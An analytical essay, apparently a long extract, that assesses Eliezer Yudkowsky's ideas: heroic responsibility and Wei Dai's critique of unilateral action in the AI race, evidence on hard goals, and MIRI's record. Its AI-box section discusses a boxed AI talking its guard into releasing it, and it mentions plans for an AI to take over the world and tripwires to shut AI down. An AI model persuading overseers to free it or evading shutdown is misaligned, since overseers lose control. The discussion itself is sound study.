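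In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky told readers to run experiments, place bets and admit when they were wrong. But his own record on AI is hard to score, partly because in 2008 he declined to give a probability of success. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum went through his old writing and concluded that dramatic and overconfident predictions had guided each stage of his career. As a young man, for example, he had expected advanced nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade. The critic later admitted that he had used the examples that came to mind and had not looked for successes. A defender replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that Yudkowsky had seen the importance of AI risk long before most people.

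Both can be right, because having a good idea early shows originality but doesn't show that someone's probabilities are accurate. On this evidence, people should take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously without adopting his level of confidence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already questioned in 2012 whether MIRI's achievements justified its confidence in itself.

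Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI on LessWrong, thinks that alignment researchers, who work on giving AI the right goals, inherited this confidence from Yudkowsky. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he complained about their "gung-ho attitude" to philosophy. He said they saw academic philosophers disagreeing and concluded that the philosophers were bad at their jobs, when the problems might just be very hard. He compared AI companies without professional philosophers to a company that tries to build a fusion reactor with engineers and no physicists. The only professional philosopher he knew of at an AI company was Amanda Askell.

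Another researcher answered that philosophers had lacked the right tools, which computer science now provides, and that too much doubt stops people from making progress. That may be true, but somebody should be able to demonstrate it. If computer science has made an old philosophical problem easier, the people using it can show philosophers the solution and see whether they accept it.

The charge about ability therefore has some merit. Yudkowsky warned readers in 2008 not to inflate their chances of success, but he later gave them a general explanation of why experts might be wrong, which people can use to dismiss experts who are right.

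### One person and the whole problem

Heroic responsibility encourages a sense of importance more directly. Harry tells Hermione that she, not McGonagall, is responsible for what happens to the other girls, and he doesn't ask what McGonagall might do about it.

One commenter thought Harry should have told McGonagall. She could have punished the bullies with much less effort and much less risk of failure, and her changes would probably have lasted long after Harry left the school. Telling her would also have given her a chance to correct him if he had misread the situation. Harry's speech doesn't rule this out, since he objects only to Hermione thinking her job is done once she has told a teacher. But a reader who remembers that the outcome is always his own fault may easily forget to ask who is better placed to help.

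In a 2014 LessWrong discussion of the idea, someone pointed out that a nurse does not know the doctor's job better than the doctor does. Another feared that if everybody took total responsibility, they would get in one another's way and burn out within a year. A nurse can avoid this and still take responsibility for the patient. If she suspects that a dose is wrong, she can ask the doctor, then the pharmacist, then a senior nurse, until somebody has properly checked it, rather than deciding on the dose herself.

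The belief that nobody else will act is sometimes correct. *Three intuitions about effective altruism* (2022) concludes from the covid pandemic that there are no "adults in the room". Its author had hoped before the pandemic that serious people would appear in a global crisis and make sure that it went well, but they didn't. Even New Zealand, which did very well, looked after its own citizens and took no responsibility for the world as a whole.

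Governments struggled with the pandemic despite large budgets and thousands of specialists. That is a good reason not to assume that someone has a global problem under control, but it isn't evidence that a particular reader can deal with it, since most people would have done worse in the governments' place.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined 100 people who could each solve 1 per cent of a problem, and so solve all of it together. If each of them instead tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01 per cent, 99 per cent is left. He thought that people who try to solve the whole problem leave useful jobs that won't solve everything, and undervalue management and maintenance because it's hard to explain how such work could save the world. Someone who disagreed with him had never heard of anyone leaving a job for that reason.

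His figures are invented, but the danger is real. There is also the opposite danger that 100 people each finish their part and the parts don't add up to a solution, so somebody has to look at the whole problem. *Path to Victory*, a 2026 post about AI safety, suggests a division of labour in which some people take heroic responsibility and use what it calls risky techniques, including Yudkowsky's advice to do the impossible, while others don't. The post adds that very few people or groups could take on the whole problem.

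That is sensible, but it leaves people to decide for themselves whether they are among the few, and those who are most sure may not be the best choice.

When Yudkowsky recognised his own mistake in 2002, he was wary of flattering himself in this way, but Harry's speech contains no warning against it. Yudkowsky's writing supports the charge about importance more than the other two, because he made each reader responsible for everything and said much less about sharing the work.

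### Wei Dai's criticism

Dai's most serious criticism is about what people will do to others. He made it on LessWrong some time after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days.

Dai started from another user's remark that if many people take heroic responsibility for their own values, a few with destructive values could ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. He thought the same was true of people with biased beliefs, and that nearly everybody has them. He argued that people are drawn to status and power for evolutionary reasons, and that pointing this out doesn't change it.

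Societies limit the damage with boards, courts, informed consent and the separation of powers. Dai thought heroic responsibility undermines these protections because it implies that a person should ignore a board or a judge when necessary to get the job done. It also makes doing so harder to criticise, since people who have praised heroes for ignoring the rules can't easily object when someone else does it.

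He believed that this way of thinking was contributing to the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He thought several laboratories were forcing the technology on humanity, and that each believed, or at least said, that trying to save the world justified this. He acknowledged that the cause might be heroic responsibility "or something equivalent" that did not come from Yudkowsky. He also thought the idea would justify Altman in fighting his board, or even oblige him to, if Altman believed the board was interfering with his mission.

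Simple arithmetic supports Dai's general worry. Suppose that five laboratories are each deciding whether to build something that is too dangerous, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If they judge independently and act alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67 per cent. If they had to follow a majority vote, it would be about 6 per cent. When each can act alone, the most mistaken member of the group decides for everyone, even if all of them mean well. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

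Real laboratories are not independent. They hire from the same universities and may share the same mistakes, in which case a vote helps less. They also watch one another, and one that would have waited may go ahead because it expects a rival to.

*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a post from November 2025, argues that admirers of determined people should first ask whether the goal is good. Its examples are Martin Luther King, who could have decided that he was only one minister in one church, and Osama bin Laden, who could have decided that leading a global jihad wasn't his job. Both took responsibility for a goal that nobody had assigned to them. One reader replied that he still respected people who follow through on their beliefs but blamed those who didn't check carefully that they were right.

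### Responsibility, power and the laboratories

One commenter replied that Dai had confused taking responsibility with seeking power. In his view, responsible people turn down money and prestige that don't serve their purpose and stay with a problem long after others would have given up, while power-seekers move to whatever is fashionable and work with whoever has what they want. He also distinguished narrow power, like Petrov's, from the power of a billion dollars, which its owner can use for almost anything and which attracts people who want to manipulate the owner. He thought Altman in particular put power before responsibility.

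The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply while it still matters. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. That might show he cared about something besides money, or only that he preferred power to money. Working on one problem for decades doesn't distinguish the two motives either, because an ambitious founder may do the same.

The commenter gave Francis Bacon, the philosopher of science, as one example of a person whom power had not corrupted. Bacon became Lord Chancellor of England and in 1621 confessed to taking bribes.

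Dai asked whether the difference in motive mattered much if power corrupts most people anyway. He pointed out that Yudkowsky, who named heroic responsibility, had also been the original advocate of building a Friendly AI to take over the world and make it safe. The commenter answered that in those days AI was not an obvious route to riches or prestige. That is true, and it makes it less likely that Yudkowsky wanted either. But a machine that could take over the world would give its makers enormous power whatever their motives, and the rest of humanity had not agreed to the plan.

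Other participants doubted that the heads of the laboratories would think Yudkowsky's idea described them. No founder of a leading laboratory appears to have cited heroic responsibility as a reason for starting or running one. The clearest evidence of Yudkowsky's more general influence is a Twitter post from February 2023, in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had got many people interested in AGI. Someone can get interested in AGI through Yudkowsky without accepting his ethics, or even while rejecting his advice.

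There is better evidence that founders reasoned in a similar way on their own. In 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg disagreed with Yudkowsky and warned that a cautious group would finish second. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, made public through a lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

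This supports Dai's view that people join the race because they think the outcome will be better if they win. But it weakens another part of his case, because if they came to think so without Yudkowsky, persuading people to stop spreading Yudkowsky's idea would have done little to prevent the race.

Yudkowsky's more direct contribution may have been the plan to race to build a Friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one. In the shortform post, Dai listed this plan among the lasting harms of Yudkowsky's early influence, although he added that Yudkowsky was now trying hard to change it. A commenter on another of Dai's posts guessed that some company leaders still have the plan in mind. The researcher who had defended the use of computer science in philosophy also defended the plan, saying that people can race to build a Friendly AI and try to ban unfriendly ones at the same time. They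 can, but a group that is racing has less time to check its work and gives its rivals a reason to hurry too.

Altman's fight with his board is weak evidence for either side. As one commenter told Dai, founders normally resist being removed from their companies, and explaining this doesn't require a theory about saving the world.

By September 2026, some executives and researchers at the laboratories felt unable to slow down safely on their own and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose limits on everyone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes.

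Harry might call that an excuse, since they were asking someone else to take charge. But if no company can stop the race by stopping alone, asking for rules that bind all of them may be the most responsible thing a company's leaders can do. Their request would be more convincing if they also accepted burdensome limits before anyone forced them to.

### Whether moral rules are enough

Yudkowsky's defenders also told Dai that he had overlooked how much Yudkowsky had written about moral rules. One quoted Yudkowsky's later fiction, in which a character's "deontology is not for sale at the price point of failure". Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results, and the character will not break such rules just to avoid failing.

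In 2008, Yudkowsky had made an argument about bias very close to Dai's. On 14 October, six days after publishing *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that evolution has given people minds that mislead them about power. A revolutionary may sincerely believe that he should take over for the good of the tribe, and then behave like the ruler he replaced. So people should not cheat to seize power, even when it seems that the tribe would benefit.

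A person can hold this view and also accept heroic responsibility. Duty can require more than following the rules without permitting anyone to break them. Hermione can obey every school rule and still have more to do. But Harry also says "no matter what" and "whatever it takes", and a reader who knows only his speech could easily take it as permission to break rules. Yudkowsky's clear warning against overriding others for a good cause appears elsewhere.

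Dai was not satisfied by the suggestion that people should combine heroic responsibility with a rule against acting alone when others think the result would be very harmful. He said that nobody had tried this combination, and that until someone showed it worked better than boards and courts, it was irresponsible to spread an idea that weakens them. The other commenter doubted that boards and courts make much difference for AI, because no board has authority over more than one company and courts can only apply existing laws.

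The defence has a larger gap. A person can found an AI company, raise money and hire researchers without lying, stealing or breaking a promise. So the usual moral rules, though they would stop him from seizing power by fraud, would let him join a race that endangers everybody. Objecting to that requires a rule about imposing risks on people who haven't agreed to them, and Harry's speech doesn't include one.

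Another commenter worried less about founders than about unstable readers, and cited the Zizians, a violent offshoot of the rationalist community. He thought some people hear "work hard" as "do some crazy violent action". He wanted a way to reach readers who would study a problem and test a solution without reaching those who would hurt anyone who disagreed with them, but nobody in the discussion had one.

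### The harm done by too little responsibility

In a separate discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a speaker who praised heroic responsibility in a talk argued that people do far more harm by taking too little of it than by taking too much. The speaker's examples were billionaires who could reduce poverty but don't, and the majority of people, who never question how farms treat animals. This harm is harder to see because nobody reports on what people fail to do. The talk came after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had promised to give his fortune to good causes and was convicted of fraud. The speaker condemned FTX's conduct but thought the community had since become too afraid of making mistakes.

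Failures to act are easy to miss. If a hundred people could each have prevented a disaster and none of them tried, the public may not think to blame any of them. Yudkowsky's field was very small for years, although many scientists could have joined it.

But when someone fails to start a useful project, another person can often start it later, whereas if someone builds a dangerous AI, there may be no chance to repair the harm. This difference is a reason to take more responsibility for research, warnings and checking other people's work, and to allow much less freedom to act alone where a mistake would be permanent.

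The critic who had imagined the 100 people largely agreed that the world would be better if most people took more responsibility, but his advice was for effective altruists, many of whom already felt responsible for too much. The same speech could therefore help readers who assume someone else will deal with every problem and harm those who already worry about all of them, and Yudkowsky couldn't control who read it.

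## Experiments: the AI-box games and studies of very hard goals

Some of Yudkowsky's claims about effort can be tested. He thought that people who set out to succeed find solutions that people who set out to do their best miss, and that unfamiliar methods can work where hard work has failed. He illustrated these claims with a series of five role-playing games. Psychologists and management researchers have separately studied hard goals in much larger experiments.

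### The AI-box games

People often told Yudkowsky that programmers could make a dangerous AI harmless by sealing it in a computer and letting it communicate only by text. He replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI would persuade its guard to let it out. Some answered that they could just say no and couldn't imagine anything that would change their minds. So he offered to play the AI in a private chat, with the other person as gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper hadn't released him after at least two hours, Yudkowsky would pay.

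Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and against David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both released him. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the minimum time, but Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future games. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up but can resist in any way, including plain stubbornness. Neither may reveal anything but the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that nobody could read the conversation and claim they would have held out.

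He reported three more games in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*. People had started offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out of the box. He thought they were curious rather than convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, then won the first game and lost the next two. Losing wrecked him for that day and the day after. He stopped playing because, he wrote, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose".

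Yudkowsky's victories support his view that a task can look impossible just because people can't see how to do it. People on an internet forum had suspected him of faking the results or having mind-control powers, since a gatekeeper only had to keep typing "no" to win. One honest win is enough to show that someone can persuade a gatekeeper, provided the gatekeeper took the game seriously. But Yudkowsky had deliberately picked an easy example, and he admitted it had never seemed impossible to him.

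The games are much weaker evidence of how good he was at them. He won three out of five, or 60 per cent, but with so few games, he might usually lose them or nearly always win them. A 95 per cent interval for his underlying success rate runs from about 23 to 88 per cent by the common Wilson method, and from 15 to 95 per cent by a more cautious one.

His opponents also differed. In 2002 Yudkowsky played only people who wanted to keep real AIs in boxes and couldn't imagine how one would persuade them. The later three came to him offering money, and stood to lose far more by giving in. The volunteer who released him in the third game later wrote that he had meant to ignore the stakes because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. The volunteer guessed that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a real motive outside the game. That is plausible, but if the stakes made no difference, there would still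 be a 3 in 10 chance that both losses would fall among the three high-stakes games.

No one compared different levels of effort, either. Yudkowsky said that he had won without a special trick, by doing it "the hard way", and that he had made a desperate effort when he lost. He ranks a desperate effort below an extraordinary one, so an admirer could say that he lost because he had slipped to a lower level. Nobody can check this while the transcripts are secret. If people judge whether a player truly intended to win by whether he won, no result could count against Yudkowsky's advice.

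Yudkowsky called the games "strictly anecdotal evidence". Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment, since a game takes only an evening. They could randomly assign half of the people playing the AI to be told to do their best and the other half to be told that only escape counts. If the first group's true win rate were 20 per cent and the second's 40 per cent, about 80 players in each group would give a four in five chance of detecting the difference.

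### Other people's games

Some later players have published their results. The LessWrong user Tuxedage lost a game in January 2013. Later that year, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reported that Tuxedage had won once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. To find out whether the win as the AI had been skill or luck, Tuxedage then played the two challengers who bid the most money, and lost to both. One of these games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words, with a fee of $300 for playing and $750 for a win.

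Like Yudkowsky, Tuxedage did badly once the stakes were high. But the money itself may not have caused the losses, because choosing the highest bidders may also select the people most confident that they can refuse.

Other players have also reported wins and losses. The AI won in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, but lost in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. These reports can't give a reliable success rate, because people are more likely to write about games that surprised them and nobody knows how many games went unreported. Still, the reports make it less likely that Yudkowsky's early wins depended on a talent only he had.

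### Specific goals and "do your best"

Yudkowsky's complaint about people who aim only to do their best resembles a well-supported finding in the psychology of work. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham spent decades studying how people perform when given a specific, difficult goal instead of being told to do their best. In a simple experiment of this kind, a researcher asks one group to solve 20 anagrams in ten minutes and another to solve as many as they can. The group given a target usually solves more.

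In the meta-analyses Locke and Latham collected, people with a specific, difficult goal outperformed people who were only trying to do their best by an average of 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. This means the average person with such a goal did better than about 66 to 79 per cent of the other group.

Epton, Currie and Armitage covered a wider range of studies, combining 384 results from randomised trials in 141 papers to isolate the effect of goal setting on behaviour. The average effect was smaller, at 0.34 standard deviations, but still positive. *Goals Gone Wild*, a 2009 critique by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, argued that managers set too many goals, but accepted that hundreds of studies had found that specific, challenging goals can improve performance.

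The usual explanation is close to Yudkowsky's. Someone who is doing his best decides for himself what counts as good enough, and may decide early that he has reached it, while someone who needs 20 anagrams and has 14 knows he hasn't finished.

But Locke and Latham expected performance to rise with the difficulty of the goal only if people were committed to it, had the ability to reach it and had no conflicting goals. Someone who takes on a problem that looks impossible can't be sure of meeting any of these conditions. He doesn't know whether he has the ability, his commitment may fade after years without results, and he probably also wants an income and a family life.

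The goal has to be specific as well as hard, and "solve Friendly AI" is hard but not very specific. Someone working on a problem that nobody has stated exactly must decide what counts as a solution, and the same freedom makes "do your best" a weak goal. So the research supports Yudkowsky's advice most strongly when the task is clear and achievable. It also gives a reason to turn a vague ambition into a goal an outsider could check, such as proving a particular theorem by June.

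### A goal that few people reach

The most relevant experiments on very hard goals are in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017). A stretch goal is one that people can't reach by working a little harder at what they already do. Advocates of such goals usually point to companies that set one and did very well. Gary and colleagues objected that this leaves out the companies that set one and failed. Most advice about perseverance has the same flaw, because it leaves out the people who persevered and failed.

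Players ran a new airline in a computer simulation. Every quarter they decided how many aircraft to buy, how many people to hire, what to charge, how much to spend on marketing and how much service to offer. An airline that grew too fast ran short of trained staff, gave poor service and lost its customers. Everyone played three rounds of ten simulated years each, and only the last round counted. The simulation had no random element, so all differences in profit came from the players' decisions.

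In the first experiment, 134 managers on an executive business course formed 50 teams. The researchers randomly gave half the teams a stretch goal of $315 million in profit and the other half a moderate goal of $60 million. Ten teams ran out of time and one made a data entry error, which left 39. In the second experiment, 59 students played alone, again with stretch or moderate goals, and could earn up to $65 for meeting them. The researchers had based the goals on the results of earlier players who were told to do their best. The moderate goal was the median result, and only the top tenth of those players had done well enough to reach the stretch goal.

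| Profit in the final round | Stretch goal | Moderate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, median | $6 million | $112–120 million |
| Managers, mean | $144 million | $112–120 million |
| Managers, standard deviation | $219 million | $113 million |
| Students, median | $185 million | $138 million |
| Students, mean | $362 million | $149 million |
| Students, standard deviation | $527 million | $115 million |

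Only 19 per cent of the managers' teams and 13 per cent of the students with a stretch goal reached it, and these figures may include a few near misses. About 10 per cent of the earlier players had done as well without any goal, so the stretch goal seems to have helped very little. This comparison is rough because the earlier players weren't part of the random assignment and may have had less practice.

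Gary and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between stretch and moderate goals in median profit, or in mean profit after they reduced the influence of extreme results. But stretch goals made the results much more varied in both experiments. A few players became very rich, while many finished far below the goal or close to bankruptcy.

Students with a stretch goal did make more large changes of strategy, as Yudkowsky recommended. A change counted as large if it altered a decision by more than 30 per cent from one quarter to the next. These students made no more small adjustments than the others, but they said they were willing to take more risks. So a goal that people can't reach by familiar methods can push them to try unfamiliar ones, though many of the students' new strategies failed.

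The students with stretch goals then began to give up on them. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their commitment at 5.4 before the first round and 4.0 before the third, while the ratings of those with moderate goals rose from 5.8 to 6.1. From these ratings and the students' earlier results, the researchers estimated that students with stretch goals were by then aiming about 47 per cent below the goal. Some players who were nearly bankrupt stopped looking for a better strategy and concentrated on surviving.

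Yudkowsky had warned against this kind of retreat. He could fairly say that these players never set out to win, because a researcher gave them a number they had no personal reason to care about. Readers of the essays choose their problem and may believe that lives depend on it. But if a demanding goal helps only people who are already determined to reach it, the essays may give everyone else a goal that they will quietly lower.

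The experiments were also gentler than the case Yudkowsky had in mind, because the stretch goal was hard but possible and players could start again after going bankrupt. Neither group was told "do your best", so the researchers were comparing a very hard goal with a moderate one, which is not the comparison Yudkowsky made.

### When a few large successes are enough

For someone who cares only about expected value, the average result matters more than the typical one. Students with stretch goals made $213 million more on average than the others, though their advantage at the median was smaller. In raw dollars, the average gap is about twice its standard error, so it may be real, but a few very successful players can easily produce such a gap in so small a group. The managers' average was only slightly higher with a stretch goal.

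Gary and colleagues suggested that very hard goals may suit investors who own shares in many new companies, since one enormous success can pay for all the failures. They might also suit winner-take-all markets. A small family business is different, because its owners may have nearly all their savings in it.

Research on an unsolved problem can resemble the investor's position. If 100 people try different methods and one succeeds, everybody can use the solution. Society may therefore want people to make attempts that are bad bets for them personally, although the 99 who fail still lose years of work. But the comparison only works if a failed attempt wastes nothing more than the effort put into it. An investor who buys 100 companies won't lose everything if one goes bankrupt, whereas Yudkowsky believed that a single failed attempt at advanced AI could kill everybody.

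In *The paradox of stretch goals* (2011), Sitkin, See and colleagues asked which organisations are in a position to pursue goals that seem impossible. The article offers a theoretical framework and reports no experiment. In *Stretch Goals*, Sitkin later defined a stretch goal as one that seems impossible with current practices, skills and knowledge, though its real chance of success may be unknown. This is very close to what Yudkowsky meant when he called Friendly AI impossible.

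In this framework, the effect of a very hard goal depends on an organisation's recent performance and its slack, meaning spare money, time or staff. An organisation that has done well lately and has plenty of slack stands to gain the most, because it can absorb a failure and learn from it. One that has done badly and has no slack is likely to respond with fear, helplessness and chaotic changes. Yet Sitkin and his colleagues expected successful organisations with slack to be the least likely to set such goals, because they see no need to gamble, and struggling ones to be the most likely.

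See, Miller and Sitkin (2023) reviewed earlier research in *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* and reached a similar conclusion. They thought such goals help only organisations with both strong recent results and spare resources, and tend to demotivate the rest. In their own survey, about half the respondents said their employer had used a stretch goal in the past year.

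If the same is true of individuals, Yudkowsky's warnings about talent and lost years were incomplete, because he said less about what else his readers should have, such as savings, a recent success to give them confidence, or a job to go back to. The people most attracted to a problem whose solution would make up for everything else may be those whose other work is going badly, and the framework predicts that attempting it will harm them most. None of these studies tested this on individual researchers.

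Some goals are useful even though nobody expects to reach them. *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems* gives the example of Vision Zero, the aim of no deaths or serious injuries on the roads. It has encouraged new safety measures and reduced severe injuries more than a goal based on what people already knew to be possible would have.

Vision Zero works partly because falling short still does a lot of good. If a country cuts its road deaths from 1,000 to 400, it has saved 600 lives. But Yudkowsky thought that coming close to Friendly AI could be worth nothing, because an AI whose goals are mostly right may be as deadly as one whose goals are entirely wrong. A partial result on paper can still help the next researcher, so people working on such problems have good reason to publish what they have.

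### Cheating and giving up

A person who aims at a result can also pretend to have reached it. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal setting as a motivator of unethical behavior*, tested this with an anagram task in which participants could misreport how much they had done. People who missed a goal were more likely to cheat than people who were trying to do their best, whether or not money depended on the goal. The effect was particularly strong among those who narrowly missed the goal.

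Misreporting a few anagrams is trivial, but the finding is awkward for Yudkowsky because people who aimed to do their best were more honest. Someone who only wants to have tried has no need to lie about the result. A researcher who won't consider herself finished until she has solved the problem, and who thinks she is one step away, has a motive to overlook the missing step. Yudkowsky's advice to keep every reason for failure in view should help, but she may be misjudging those reasons. She would do better to have the work checked by someone who gains nothing if it is right.

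Hard goals can also make people worse at working together. In negotiation experiments, they have improved individual performance but reduced the two sides' combined profit. Researchers working on a shared problem might likewise make less progress together if each is determined to be the one who solves it.

The other way to end an unmet goal is to give it up. Yudkowsky called learning when to lose hope an important skill. In 2003, psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues published three studies of how people deal with goals they can't reach. They questioned 115 students, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. People who found it easier to abandon unattainable goals and take up new ones generally reported higher well-being.

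These studies used questionnaires, so they can't show whether giving up made people happier or whether happier people find it easier to move on. The goals they covered were also already out of reach. Someone working on an unsolved problem usually has to decide whether to stop before anyone knows if the goal is attainable, and may be right to continue even if stopping would make him feel better. He has to weigh his well-being against the chance of success, particularly when other people's lives depend on the result. Well-being matters a good deal for AI safety workers who report distress, and having other work they value would help them.

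Yudkowsky gave up the AI-box games after two defeats, though he described himself as a sore loser. He still had Friendly AI to work on. He could see exactly when he had lost a game, but he had no such signal of failure for Friendly AI.

### Hours and years

Most of these experiments last minutes or hours, the time scale on which Yudkowsky said he struggled most to persevere. They give good support to his preference for a definite result over a vague promise of effort, when the result is specific and achievable. The airline experiments cast doubt on whether raising the goal further keeps improving performance, especially on complicated tasks where new methods often fail.

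None of the participants spent ten years on an unsolved problem. The anagram solvers knew that solutions existed, and the airline players saw their profits every quarter. A researcher on an unsolved problem may go for years without learning whether she is close. In that time she may also become more skilled or find colleagues who see what she missed, which can't happen in an afternoon. So neither people's poor results with a stretch goal in a three-round game nor their successes with 20 anagrams show whether a determined person will succeed at a long project.

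Testing the advice over years would be expensive. Suppose a funder randomly assigned researchers either to solve an open problem or to make as much progress on one as they could, and after ten years 10 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second had solved their problem. The funder would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Far fewer people worked on Friendly AI in 2008. Counting partial results would allow smaller groups, but somebody would first have to decide which partial results lead towards a solution that nobody has yet found.

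## The record of the institute that acted on the essays

Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, has spent more than ten years on the problem he wrote his advice for. He told readers to aim at a solution and not to count effort as success. By that standard MIRI has failed so far, and its leaders have said so.

In 2008 Yudkowsky hoped that a small, privately funded team would work out the theory of Friendly AI and then build one before anybody built an unfriendly AI. He described the task similarly in 2013, when he and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, met Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt (then a graduate student in computer science) and Dario Amodei (then a biophysicist). According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, so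 MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He wanted to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems, find the money to pay them, and leave most of the community-building to CFAR.

Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would start the technical work, but he also had other reasons to do it. He thought it attracted more capable people and got more attention from universities than strategy research did. He also expected to learn things that he could learn only by doing the work, such as how much harder it is to build a Friendly AI than a merely powerful one.

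Yudkowsky had never had much hope of making a careless project's AI safe by giving it results decades later. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the beginning, and far more than any existing project did. So the plan would work only if somebody completed the theory and a careful team used it before a careless one finished its AI. Both were unlikely. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance of both would be 4 per cent.

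### Karnofsky's criticism and the institute's reply

On its blog, Karnofsky's charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) called the risks of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed them off, but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. Two years later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky wrote that he thought the institute's work would probably not affect the risk of human extinction, but that if it did, it would increase the risk.

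He asked readers to imagine that the institute had finished a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AI on. The proof might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might leave something out, as still happens in cryptography after decades of work on such proofs. The AI might also have a false picture of the world that didn't show until it had changed its surroundings. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

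Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI, such as a route-planning program that scores the possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then act on the answer. He believed that a very capable tool would be much safer than an agent and could help people work out how to build a safe agent later. He complained that the institute had hardly discussed the idea. He also gave a probability of over 90 per cent that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, because AI would develop in ways nobody had foreseen.

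Karnofsky criticised the organisation just as severely. The institute had published little, had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to test itself. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were more rational than other people, but he saw no achievements, such as successful businesses or major prizes, to support this. He feared that the belief let them blame other people's irrationality when an argument failed to persuade, instead of improving the argument. In 2009 somebody had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund for future work on the subject, because he thought withholding it from the institute would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating it.

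Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute was undergoing comprehensive changes. He later explained that it had spent its early years building a community because a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough gifted people who cared about the problem. He also admitted that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their rationality.

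He disagreed with Karnofsky's recommendation to build AI tools rather than agents. He argued that tools had hidden dangers too, and that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent. AI companies have since built many agents, so he was right about the incentives. Karnofsky may still have been right that tools are safer, but recommending them wouldn't have been enough.

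Karnofsky's complaint about testing applies to the essays as well as the institute. Yudkowsky told people not to consider themselves finished until they had solved the problem, but he gave them no way to tell after three years whether they were getting closer. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation concerned with events thirty years away can't get quick feedback on its main work. That is true of Friendly AI as a whole, but outside mathematicians could still judge individual results, and the institute had published few.

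### Which impossible problem?

Someone who decides to attempt an impossible problem still has to choose which one. The institute could have worked on a complete theory of Friendly AI or on measures that would make imperfect systems somewhat safer. Its own supporters raised the second option early on.

One of them was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In a conversation with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn said he would like more tools to make AI development safer, such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky doubted that anybody could do useful work of this kind so early. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

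In the 2013 discussion, Steinhardt described a trade-off between technical work and persuasion. The more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in a project it can be added. Designing for safety from the start takes less technical work, but someone has to persuade the builders to do it. Amodei asked why safety had to begin at the lowest level. He asked whether a vision system as good as the human brain's would already be unsafe if Google built it with neural networks whose inner workings nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said he would be happy to use such a system as one part of a Friendly AI if the learning method was well understood, but he still denied that anyone could make a finished AI safe.

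They also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky accepted that 1,000 successful trials make a failure in the next one unlikely, as long as it is the same kind of trial. But he argued that a superintelligent AI acting in the world differs too much from a weaker version in a simulation, and that it may also have rewritten parts of itself in the meantime. If he was right, tests and tripwires can't guarantee that a superintelligence will be safe. They could still keep a less capable AI under control while people learned from it, and how useful that is depends on how gradually AI improves.

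Companies built the most capable AIs by training very large neural networks, without waiting for a theory. Amodei moved into AI and co-founded one of those companies, Anthropic. People who knew how to monitor and correct neural networks could help these companies immediately, but an incomplete theory of Friendly AI was of little use to anyone who hadn't designed an AI around it. MIRI would probably have had more influence on the AIs people actually built if it had worked on partial safety measures, although Yudkowsky still expects such measures to fail against a superintelligence.

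MIRI lowered its aim somewhat. By about 2016 it was moving away from an AI that would carry out humanity's values in general, towards one that would do a single limited task, such as preventing anybody from building an unfriendly AI. This more limited AI would still have had to work the first time.

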